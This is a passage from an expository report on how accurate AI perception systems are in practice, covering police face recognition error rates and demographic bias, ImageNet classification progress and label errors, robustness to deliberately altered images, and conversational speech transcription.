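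The Met's false-alarm rate is about fifty times lower than the laboratory's rate for a shorter watchlist. A stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of individual deployments, lists a minimum threshold of 0.64, and Mansfield found no false alarms at that setting. But a stricter threshold also makes the system miss more wanted people, and the log doesn't record these misses. Counting them requires knowing who was in the crowd, which is why the laboratory needed recruits.

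### What to divide by

The Met divides false alerts by faces scanned, which gives 0.0003%. The share of alerts that were false is much higher, but it is still at most about 1% if each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert. In Cardiff in 2017, the share was 93%.

Critics also question the value of correct alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not the serious wanted criminals the police say they are looking for. The watchlist includes people under court orders, and officers may stop them simply to check that they are complying. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, the Met stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The first four deployments in the Met's 2026 log produced 33 alerts, none recorded as false, but only 15 arrests.

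The logs also class some alerts as "true alerts unconfirmed". On one December day in Manchester, cameras scanned 40,766 faces and raised 15 alerts, of which the Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 13 as confirmed and two as unconfirmed. If even 3% of the Met's alerts were unconfirmed, they would outnumber its ten false ones, so the error rate per alert would depend a good deal on how many of them were correct.

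Two recent London trials of live facial recognition had almost the same false-alarm rate, but only one produced correct alerts. The Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026 and made more than 170 arrests, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). The cameras scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert, though Statewatch's *England* (2026) noted that the force had not released its full evaluation. British Transport Police scanned just over 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026. The system's only alert was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

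Both trials had a false-alarm rate of about 0.0002% per face scanned, but false alarms made up under 1% of alerts in Croydon and all of the alerts at the stations. Either very few people on the watchlist passed through the stations or the cameras missed them, and the published figures don't show which.

### Worse photographs

The laboratory's 2022 test also shows how much accuracy depends on the image. When the researchers searched 178,400 images using still photographs of the recruits, NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. On live video it found 89% of the recruits. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the live system also required a score above the threshold, but faces are also harder to recognize on video than in still portraits. Recognition worsened when the area in front of the camera was crowded. Only 83% of recruits under 20 triggered a correct alert, partly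 because taller people hid them.

Even moderately poor photographs raise the error rate sharply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best mugshot program in NIST's results missed about one person in 30 when kiosk pictures were searched against visa photographs, compared with one in 500 on mugshots. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 programs were more than 99% accurate at matching a posed photograph to a visa photograph, but none reached 99% when matching an unposed photograph to a kiosk picture.

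A kiosk picture is still much better than most crime footage, where the face may be small, blurred, turned away or half covered. The Federation of American Scientists says errors under such conditions can be many orders of magnitude more common than in a controlled comparison of two portraits. It gives no exact rate because researchers have no large collection of such pictures with known identities. In its study of airport boarding, NIST also warns that cameras and surroundings can make accuracy in actual use differ from its estimates.

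### Who gets the false alarms

The largest study of demographic gaps is Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). They ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and border crossing photographs. The researchers had each person's recorded race for the mugshots, and used country of birth as a stand-in for race for the others.

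False alarm rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good application photographs, false alarms were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. Several programs developed in China had low false alarm rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data accounts for part of the gap. False alarms were also more common for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged.

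Most operators set one threshold for everybody. If two strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores than two strangers from another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group. With a hundredfold gap in false match rates, like that between the first two rows of the crowd table, one camera could be right in nine alarms out of ten for one group and wrong in eleven out of twelve for another, if equally few people in each group were wanted.

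The industry replied that face recognition should not be judged by the average program. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed to six suppliers of search programs whose false-alarm rates showed no detectable demographic gap, including suppliers to the FBI and US border control. A biometrics trade association complained, in Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*, that the media paid too much attention to the poor performers. Grother and colleagues had already reported the exceptions and advised every operator to find out how its own program performs.

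In later NIST tests of one-to-one matching, even highly accurate programs wrongly matched people in some demographic groups far more often than in others. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the top program of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. Across the ten best programs, the false-match rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Since 2018, these gaps have narrowed in some developers' programs and widened in others.

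The most extreme ratios need some caution because narrow groups give noisy estimates, and wrongly labelled visa photographs, which count as false matches, may be more common in some countries. Klare, of the vendor ROC, told the federation privately that the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice, but outsiders can't check that figure.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people, which Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) called disturbing. The Met's report had described the sample as very small and the imbalance as not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black and everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert,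 eight or more of the ten alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, the chance would be about 1%.

### The UK's police database

British police also search for suspects after a crime, using stills from CCTV, phones and doorbells. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The German company Cognitec supplied the software.

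The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software on photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets recruited for the 2022 test. Researchers searched a set of about 180,000 images 3,513 times for people who were in it and 3,914 times for people who were not.

| Group | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
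|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed about 8% of the people it should have found. Higher similarity scores for all pairs of faces, true and false alike, could alone explain the results for Asian people but not those for Black people, for whom the software made both more false matches and more misses.

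The 0.04% rate for white people can represent only one or two searches, so the apparent 140-fold gap between Black and white people is imprecise, although the difference was statistically significant. The test was also easier than real use, because the photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the real database is about a hundred times larger. Such errors put people already in the database at risk, because they may turn up as candidates for a crime they had nothing to do with.

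The Home Office said that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every candidate, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no significant demographic variation at suitable settings. Cognitec said in its defence that the police were using an old version, and it described several later upgrades in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

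The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) expressed disappointment that nobody had told the data regulator about the bias earlier, despite regular contact. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cited documents showing that officials had known about the bias for over a year. Police forces had persuaded them to reverse a measure against it because the measure reduced the number of potential suspects that searches produced. The measure was probably a higher threshold, in which case the forces were accepting more false matches, mostly for Black and Asian people, in exchange for fewer misses.

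### From a match to an arrest

The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of those arrested were Black. Better software might have prevented some of these arrests, but the errors occurred at more than one stage of the process.

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, and it took him two years to clear his name. A face recognition search had proposed him as a possible match for a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face, which could not support a reliable identification. Police arrested him without corroborating evidence and so failed to catch a predictable error.

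Porcha Woodruff's case is more clearly a failure of investigation. Police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The search had returned the wrong woman, but surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An officer could have ruled Woodruff out by comparing her with the footage, without knowing anything about face recognition.

The way investigators search makes such mistakes likely. Grother and colleagues note that investigators often search without a similarity threshold and get a fixed list of perhaps 50 candidates. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are innocent. A more accurate program can't prevent this, and a larger database will tend to contain closer lookalikes.

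The outcome then depends on the person who reviews the list. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task, even with unlimited time, and that ability varies widely. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the software is often more accurate than its human checker and tends to fail on the hardest faces, so the checker may be unable to spot its errors. In some cases, police have made suggestive remarks that led witnesses to confirm the match. A detective may then treat the witness's confirmation as independent evidence, although the software chose the face that the witness saw.

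British inspectors found similar weaknesses in 2026. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* (2026) reported that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before acting on it. About a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for identification evidence. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that manual checks protect the public from the software's bias.

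Shops have fewer safeguards than police. From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, expelled some of them, and searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the errors to poor photographs, badly trained employees and the company's choice of stores, which were disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Federal regulators found more false alarms in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

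Rite Aid's errors began with poor watchlist pictures and inadequate safeguards. The crowd example is also especially relevant to a shop, because it scans customers all day and few of them are on its list. An employee who has seen only a handful of alerts cannot know that most may be wrong.

Poorly chosen thresholds also cause errors in commercial products. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition, it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, while it recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU replied that the system was dangerous because it was so inaccurate at its default threshold and came with too little guidance. Both had a point, because an accurate program can become unreliable if the vendor leaves customers to run it at an unsuitable threshold.

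### Missing records

Error rates for most deployments of face recognition are not public. The British logs are unusually detailed, but they omit misses. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live recognition. The inspectors found that forces often could not tell how effective their database searches were.

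There is even less data on errors in the United States. New York's police made 2,878 arrests after face recognition searches in the first five years of use, but that total does not show how many of those arrested were innocent. The national count of nine wrongful arrests does not give an error rate either, because it includes only documented cases and nobody knows how many searches police have made.

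## Image classification on standard, new and deliberately altered images

Deep neural networks transformed image classification several years before they transformed NIST's face searches. The main evidence comes from the annual ImageNet contest, whose classification task ran from 2010 to 2017. Networks passed the usually cited human score on that task in 2015. But in 2020 they were still well behind people on new photographs of the same kinds of object, and in 2024 the best network misclassified about a quarter of pictures altered to mislead networks.

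### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. The ImageNet contest used 1,000 of the categories, from dog breeds to cowboy boots, with about 1.2 million photographs for training and 100,000 for testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers took pictures from Flickr and search engines and paid online workers to check them. Each picture has one official label.

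A photograph labeled "desk" may also show a laptop and a mug, so a program that answers "laptop" isn't really wrong. The contest therefore used top-5 scoring, in which the program names five categories and is counted correct if the official label is among them.

The last column of the table counts halvings of the error.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Halvings since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
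| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 0.13 |
| 2012 | **AlexNet**, the first deep neural network to win | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 0.80 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 0.91 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.26 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 0.41 |

Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet. Earlier winners had used hand-designed formulas to measure features such as edges and textures, and only their later steps learned from examples. AlexNet learned directly from the raw colour values. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and its developers made training a network of that size practical by using graphics processors.

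### A jump or a steeper slope?

In 2012 the error fell five times as far on the logarithmic scale as it had in 2011, a drop that would have taken about five years at the earlier pace. On that scale, it fell even further in both 2014 and 2015. From 2012 to 2015 the error halved about every 16 months, roughly as fast as the error in one-to-one face matching fell between 2002 and 2010.

The comparison with 2011 relies on a single earlier interval, and the contest changed 321 of its 1,000 categories in 2011 and 90 in 2012. Comparing the 2012 entries with each other is a cleaner test, because they all classified the same pictures. AlexNet had an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the best entry that used older methods. Xerox's group, which had won in 2011, entered again and got 27.1%, slightly worse than its winning result. AlexNet's lead over its 2012 rivals was about as large as its lead over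 the 2011 winner, and the change of categories can't explain it.

So the error rate did drop suddenly in 2012, by about two thirds of a halving, and it fell faster afterwards than before. More training data did not cause the faster fall, because the contest data stayed the same from 2012 on, as ImageNet (2016) confirmed for that year's contest. The results of Hestness and colleagues suggest that a new method brings only a one-time gain. If so, the later falls needed further improvements in design and more computing power.

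In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and most used deep networks. The networks also grew deeper. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*) won with networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as a leading network had the year before. Like several other winners, they combined the answers of more than one network.

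The blogger srconstantin noted that the error fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale from 2010 to 2016, with a break in 2012. But the line bends near its end, with a halving time of about three years between 2015 and 2017.

In ImageNet's published results for its 2016 contest, the error rates of the first and second teams differed by 40 pictures in 100,000, which could easily be chance. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification task after 2017.

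### How well people do

The human error rate usually cited for ImageNet is about 5%. The textbook compares it with ResNet's 3.57% to date "super-human" performance to 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for untrained people, who don't know that many of the 1,000 categories exist. They therefore relied on two people who had practised, and the 5% figure comes from one of them.

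One annotator practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures at about one a minute, with the list of categories and 13 examples of each on the screen. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. The other practised on 100 pictures and got 12.0% of 258 test pictures wrong. In nearly half of these errors, the annotator had overlooked the right category.

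Allowing for sampling error, the better annotator's true error rate is between about 4% and 6%, so ResNet probably beat that person. But 37% of this person's errors came from confusing similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 24% came from not thinking of the right category. More practice would probably have removed many of these errors. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors were on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, while the person made no errors of that kind.

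AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that machines took three years to go from untrained to trained human level. Five untrained people working without a time limit had a median error of 19%. In 2012 AlexNet became the first entry to beat that, and in 2015 ResNet beat the better annotator. The estimate depends on which people the machines are compared with, as the next table shows.

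| People | Top-5 error | First winner to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of five untrained people | 26% | 2011 |
| Median of the five | 19% | 2012 |
| Annotator with 100 practice pictures | 12.0% | 2013 |
| Best of the five | 11% | 2014 |
| Annotator with 500 practice pictures | 5.1% | 2015 |

The passage took one year counting from the best untrained person and four years counting from the worst. No two of these people saw quite the same pictures under the same conditions, so the order of the middle rows means little.

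Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a more careful test. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, with exercises on dogs, monkeys and other difficult groups, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. They then labelled 2,000 pictures, half of them from ImageNet. People and programs got one guess per picture, and the guess counted as right if it matched any valid label.

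On the ImageNet pictures, the five people's error rates ranged from 2.7% to 8.1%. The best network's was 4.5%, better than two of the people and worse than three. Shankar and colleagues judged the latest networks of 2020 to be on par with their best person because the margins of error overlapped. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, though, the best person's error rate was below 1%, while the best network's was 5%.

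By this test, machines reached the level of trained people around 2020, five years later than the textbook date, and weren't yet superhuman. One reason for the difference is that a program allowed five guesses can avoid making fine distinctions. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can list them all. A weakness of the new test is that three of the five people had seen the test pictures while preparing the answer key, although they then took a six-month break.

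### Wrong labels and the later plateau

After the contest ended, researchers kept using ImageNet but mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) reported a top-1 error of 18.7% for its strongest single network. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues tested two later networks in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and measured errors of 10.2% for EfficientNet-L2, from 2020, and 8.7% for EVA-02, published in 2024. The error nearly halved between 2017 and 2020, but at the pace of the next four years, halving it again would take well over a decade.

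Some of the errors may come from the answer key. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers who labelled the pictures only checked whether one proposed label fitted each picture. They did not choose the best label or list all those that applied. If a search for "picket fence" returned a wedding photograph with a fence in the background, the official answer became "picket fence", and a program that named the bride's gown was marked wrong.

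Estimates of how many labels are wrong differ widely. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated 0.3%, based on wrong labels they noticed while inspecting mistakes on 1,500 pictures. That method would tend to miss a wrong label that was among the program's five guesses, because the program's answer would then count as correct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of the relabelling studies, estimates about 20%.

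In the most thorough count, by Volkov and colleagues, seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 pictures in the public test set with help from several models. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. In 3.8% of the pictures, nothing belongs to any of the 1,000 categories, and in another 8.3% the official label is not among the correct ones.

A third of the pictures also show objects from more than one category. Earlier estimates were much lower, at 11.0% in Northcutt and colleagues' 2021 work on label errors and up to 21.6% elsewhere. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to an early rule that annotators should label every visible object. They later dropped the rule because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as an answer, which more checking cannot resolve.

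*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reported that recent models' answers had begun to score higher than ImageNet's official labels when both were checked against labels that people had reassessed. Gains in accuracy on the official labels had also become a weaker guide to gains on the reassessed ones.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, then reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models on a part of ImageNet where several labels can count as correct. The models scored about 97%, and nearly half of their supposed mistakes weren't mistakes, so their true error rate was closer to 1.5% than 3%. But 40% of the mistakes were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so the error rate could fall further.

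Correcting the answer key hardly lowered the measured error of the best networks. The table covers only pictures that show at least one valid category, and combines Volkov and colleagues' results for pictures with one label and pictures with several.

| Model | Error on original labels | Error on new labels | New error where the original label was right | New error where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
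| EfficientNet-L2 | 10.2% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 65% |
| EVA-02 | 8.7% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 22.4% | 19% | 56% |

EVA-02 gained some points for answers that the old key had wrongly rejected and lost nearly as many for answers that the key had wrongly accepted. About two thirds of its remaining errors fall on the 9% of pictures with a wrong official label. Those pictures may be hard for everyone, as when two species of snake look nearly identical. EVA-02 may also have learned the original workers' labeling habits from ImageNet's training pictures, whose labels came from the same process. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, does better than EVA-02 on the mislabeled pictures and far worse on the rest, which suggests that these habits explain some of EVA-02's errors on the mislabeled ones.

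If so, the training labels contribute to the plateau, because a network trained on flawed labels can agree almost perfectly with the labellers and still be wrong wherever they were wrong.

A newer, more general model is not necessarily better at an old narrow task. Overall, GPT-5.4 made more than twice as many errors as EVA-02, even on the new labels. The comparison isn't quite even, because the official category names often misdescribe the pictures, which puts a general model that relies on the names at a disadvantage. But annotators saw suggestions from general models while checking the new labels, which may have biased the labels slightly in such models' favour.

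### The price of further gains

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) analysed 1,058 papers on image classification and four other tasks, and found that computing needs had risen rapidly in each and had been central to the improvements. It predicted that cost would constrain further progress unless methods became much more efficient. It also found that computing needs were growing faster than the known theoretical minimum, which left room for methods that need less computing.

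Adding training data had also become an inefficient way to reduce errors. The best network in the test by Shankar and colleagues had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, about 800 times as many as the ImageNet training set. Its error was 4.5%, about 30% lower than the 6.4% of the best network without extra data. That much more data should have halved the error three times, to about an eighth, based on the exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured for image classification. The two networks differed in design, and the Instagram pictures lacked ImageNet's checked labels, so the comparison gives only a rough indication of how far the returns from more data had fallen.

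### New photographs of the same categories

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested whether low error on ImageNet carries over to new pictures. It introduced a new test set, ImageNet-V2, built by following the original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. On a new test set built in a similar way for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower.

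The models ranked in almost the same order on the new pictures as on the old ones, and each point gained on the old set brought more than a point on the new one. Overfitting was the natural explanation, because developers had been tuning their programs to the same test pictures for years, but it should have made the newest models' gains shrink on the new pictures. The study concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models could not handle the difference.

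Shankar and colleagues gave both sets to their five trained people. The table shows errors with one guess, counting any valid label as right.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older network | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| Best network without extra data | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Best network with a billion extra pictures | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Median of five people | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Person with the fewest errors on ImageNet | 2.7% | 3.5% |

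With the fairer scoring, the networks' losses shrank to between 5 and 8 points, so ambiguous labels probably account for part of the original drop. The people's scores changed by less than one point between the old and new pictures, which suggests that the remaining losses reflect a weakness in the networks.

The gap between errors on the old and new pictures narrowed in percentage points but widened as a ratio. ResNet-50's error rate was about 8 points higher on the new pictures, and the best network's was about 6 points higher. But ResNet-50 made 1.5 times as many errors on the new pictures as on the old, while the best network made 2.3 times as many. Projecting the error on new pictures from the halving time on old ones would therefore have been too optimistic.

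There is less evidence on more recent models. ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, uses newly collected photographs and tries to control for biases in ordinary picture collections. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a recent model trained on pictures with text, on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2. Their figures imply that both models gave the official answer on about 58% of ObjectNet pictures and 60% of ImageNet-V2 pictures. By this measure, ObjectNet was only slightly harder for the pair, but the measure is crude because it counts a picture only if both models get it right.

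The new sets also contain label errors. When the two models agreed, their shared answer differed from ImageNet-V2's label 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the corrected ImageNet labels. Volkov and colleagues infer that at least 436 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 labels and at least 436 of ObjectNet's 18,574 are wrong.

ImageNet itself includes toys, drawings and other stylised depictions of objects. Among pictures with a single label, accuracy fell by 10 points on these depictions for EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, and by 2 points for GPT-5.4. Broad training seems to help most when a picture is unlike the usual examples, though GPT-5.4 was still less accurate than EfficientNetV2.

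### Deliberately altered images

Errors have fallen far more slowly on deliberately altered pictures. The changes are chosen to make a network fail, though they are tiny, at most about 3% of the possible range for each pixel. Researchers have known of the problem since 2013. The main defence is to train networks on altered pictures too, which takes several times as much computation.

On CIFAR-10, the usual test, the best networks classify almost 100% of unaltered pictures correctly. RobustBench is a public ranking of networks by their accuracy on altered versions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best results of 2023 were 70.7% and then 71.1%, and that their own network reached 73.7%. At that pace, the error, still 26%, would take about seven years to halve. The defence also made their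 network less accurate on unaltered pictures, 6% of which it got wrong.

To see whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network does, N is the network's size, D is the number of training pictures and E is the floor. The formula is the learning curve with a separate term for network size. The fit showed that earlier record holders used networks too large for their data. A network less than a third of the size, using the same amount of computation, did about one point better.

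The fit also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing anyone used. Reaching the human level, which they put at about the same figure, would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. This is up to a billion times what their best network needed. The exact number is unreliable because the curve is nearly flat close to its limit, so a slight change in the fit greatly changes the number of calculations needed. But relying on more computing alone would be impractical even if the estimate were wrong by several factors of ten.

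Ignatov's simulations showed that a fitted floor can be an artefact, so the researchers looked for independent evidence. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that their best network had misclassified. They got about 64% right, some 25 percentage points less than on the unaltered versions. Assuming people would name all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit.

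People failed partly because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels, and the team classed 727 as invalid. In 39% of these, the alteration had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, such as an animal of the wrong species, and most people made the same mistake as the network. No program should be expected to give the original label for such a picture.

| | Error on all altered pictures | Error without the invalid ones |
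|---|---|---|
| Best network of 2024 | 26.3% | 20.5% |
| Average of three people | 9.5% | 3.5% |

In figures from Bartoldson and colleagues, removing invalid pictures lowers the human and network error rates by about six points each. The gap therefore stays at 17 points, and the network's error rate goes from nearly three times the human rate to nearly six times. This only partly supports their argument that invalid pictures make networks look further from human level than they are.

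The human figures are rough because they come from three researchers who knew the purpose of the test. The comparison also favoured people, because the alterations targeted the network. Alterations designed to fool people might raise the human error rate.

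## Transcribing conversational speech

Speech recognition software for telephone calls improved quickly in the 1990s and then seemed to stop improving. In 2010 a writer declared the field dead. Deep neural networks cut errors sharply the next year, and by 2022 the best published error rate was less than a third of the 2004 rate. These rates come from clear recordings, mostly of Americans, with each speaker on a separate line. Error rates have been much higher with distant microphones, overlapping talk or other groups of speakers.

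### Counting wrong words

A program can get a word wrong, leave it out or write a word that nobody said. The word error rate adds up these substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), and divides the total by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "we should leave for the airport at nine" and the program writes "we should leave the air port at five". The program has left out "for", replaced "airport" with "air", inserted "port" and replaced "nine" with "five". It has made four errors in eight spoken words, an error rate of 50%. Writing "five" could make someone leave four hours early, but it counts as only one error, half as many as the harmless split of "airport". The rate can exceed 100% because a program can insert any number of words.

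For decades, most transcription programs chose the words W that make P(W)·P(A|W) as large as possible, where A is the recorded sound. An acoustic model supplies P(A|W), the probability of that sound if someone said those words. A language model supplies P(W), the probability that someone would say them. Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (2010), an essay that declared speech recognition dead, gives the example of "serve as the inspiration", which is ten times as likely as the similar-sounding "serve as the installation". The program should write "installation" only if the recorded sound is more than ten times as probable with that word as with "inspiration".

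### The Switchboard record

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. The usual test set, from NIST's 2000 evaluation, has 40 speakers and about 21,400 words. The same evaluation included calls from CallHome, a collection in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. CallHome is harder for programs because the speech is more casual.

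Early error rates on Switchboard were very high, though the starting point is uncertain. Fortner's essay gives 90% for 1993. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a 1995 abstract that put the rate at around 70% until shortly before it was written. According to ISIP, a speech research group, the best program in the April 1995 evaluation got 43% of words wrong when it adapted to each speaker and 50% when it did not.

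The table shows the record from 1995 onward. The figures for 2000 to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015).

| Date | Best word error rate | Test calls | Halving time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 43% | 1995 evaluation | – |
| March 2000 | 19.3% | 2000 evaluation | 4 years |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 2004 evaluation | 13 years |
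| May 2015 | 8.0% | 2000 evaluation | 11 years |
| October 2016 | 5.8% | 2000 evaluation | 3 years |
| Early 2022 | 4.3% | 2000 evaluation | 12 years |

A Cambridge University program achieved the 19.3% error rate on Switchboard. NIST (2000) lists the program's error rate on Switchboard and CallHome together as 25.4%, made up of 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions. This implies a rate of about 31% on the CallHome half. About 65% of the utterances contained at least one mistake, so a reader would have had trouble following most conversations.

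The 2004 evaluation used a different set of calls, which were probably harder than those from 2000. One IBM network got 7.2% of words wrong on the calls from 2000 and 10.1% on those from 2004 (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). Progress was therefore probably faster before 2004 than the table suggests, and slower from 2004 to 2015.

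### "Rest in Peas"

In his May 2010 essay, Fortner wrote that accuracy had levelled off in 2001 at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%, so computers made ten times as many errors. More data and computing power had made no difference, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found no change when they checked again in 2006. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere, and none of Microsoft's speech projects still aimed at human-level accuracy.

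His explanation was that the sound of speech doesn't carry enough information, so a computer would have to understand what people mean. Attempts to give computers grammar and word meanings had stalled too. He left open whether computers face a fundamental limit, but concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end.

That conclusion was largely right about the method. The acoustic models of the time used Gaussian mixtures, which describe each small unit of sound with its own set of bell curves. Saon and colleagues recalled that IBM had seen no gain from distinguishing more than about 10,000 units with these models, but their deep networks kept improving up to 32,000. They suspected that the old models needed enough examples of each unit separately, whereas a network shares what it learns between units.

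The essay mistook the end of a method for the end of progress on the task. Fortner also took 2002 to be the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* page lists further tests on telephone calls in 2003 and 2004. By 2004 the best error rate had fallen to 15.2%. After that, NIST tested only speech from meetings. The flat line after 2004 therefore partly reflects a lack of measurement, and the loss of funding meant fewer people were trying to lower the error rate.

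The 2% estimate of human error was also too low. When researchers later had professionals transcribe the calls from the 2000 test, even the best had an error rate of 5.1%. The gap that Fortner described as tenfold was closer to fourfold in 2000 and threefold in 2004.

Nobody could have predicted the coming change from the error curve, though. Neural networks had long been tried in speech recognition, with poor results. ISIP describes a 1996 workshop where a system built partly on a neural network got its error down to 59%, while two other projects reached about 45%. A psychologist commenting on Language Log recalled a 1996 job interview at BBN, a leading speech laboratory, where he said he wanted to work on neural networks and the engineers almost laughed him out of the room.

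Judging by their published reply, the essay's critics did not foresee the change either. Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called the essay poorly informed and compared it to declaring aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. The column blamed false assumptions about the technology and misuse of it. This fairly defends the software of 2010 but gives no reason to expect fewer errors.

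### Deep networks, 2011 to 2016

The improvement came a year later, when Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*. On telephone calls from the 2003 evaluation, the error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. This was nearly as large as the sudden drop on ImageNet in 2012.

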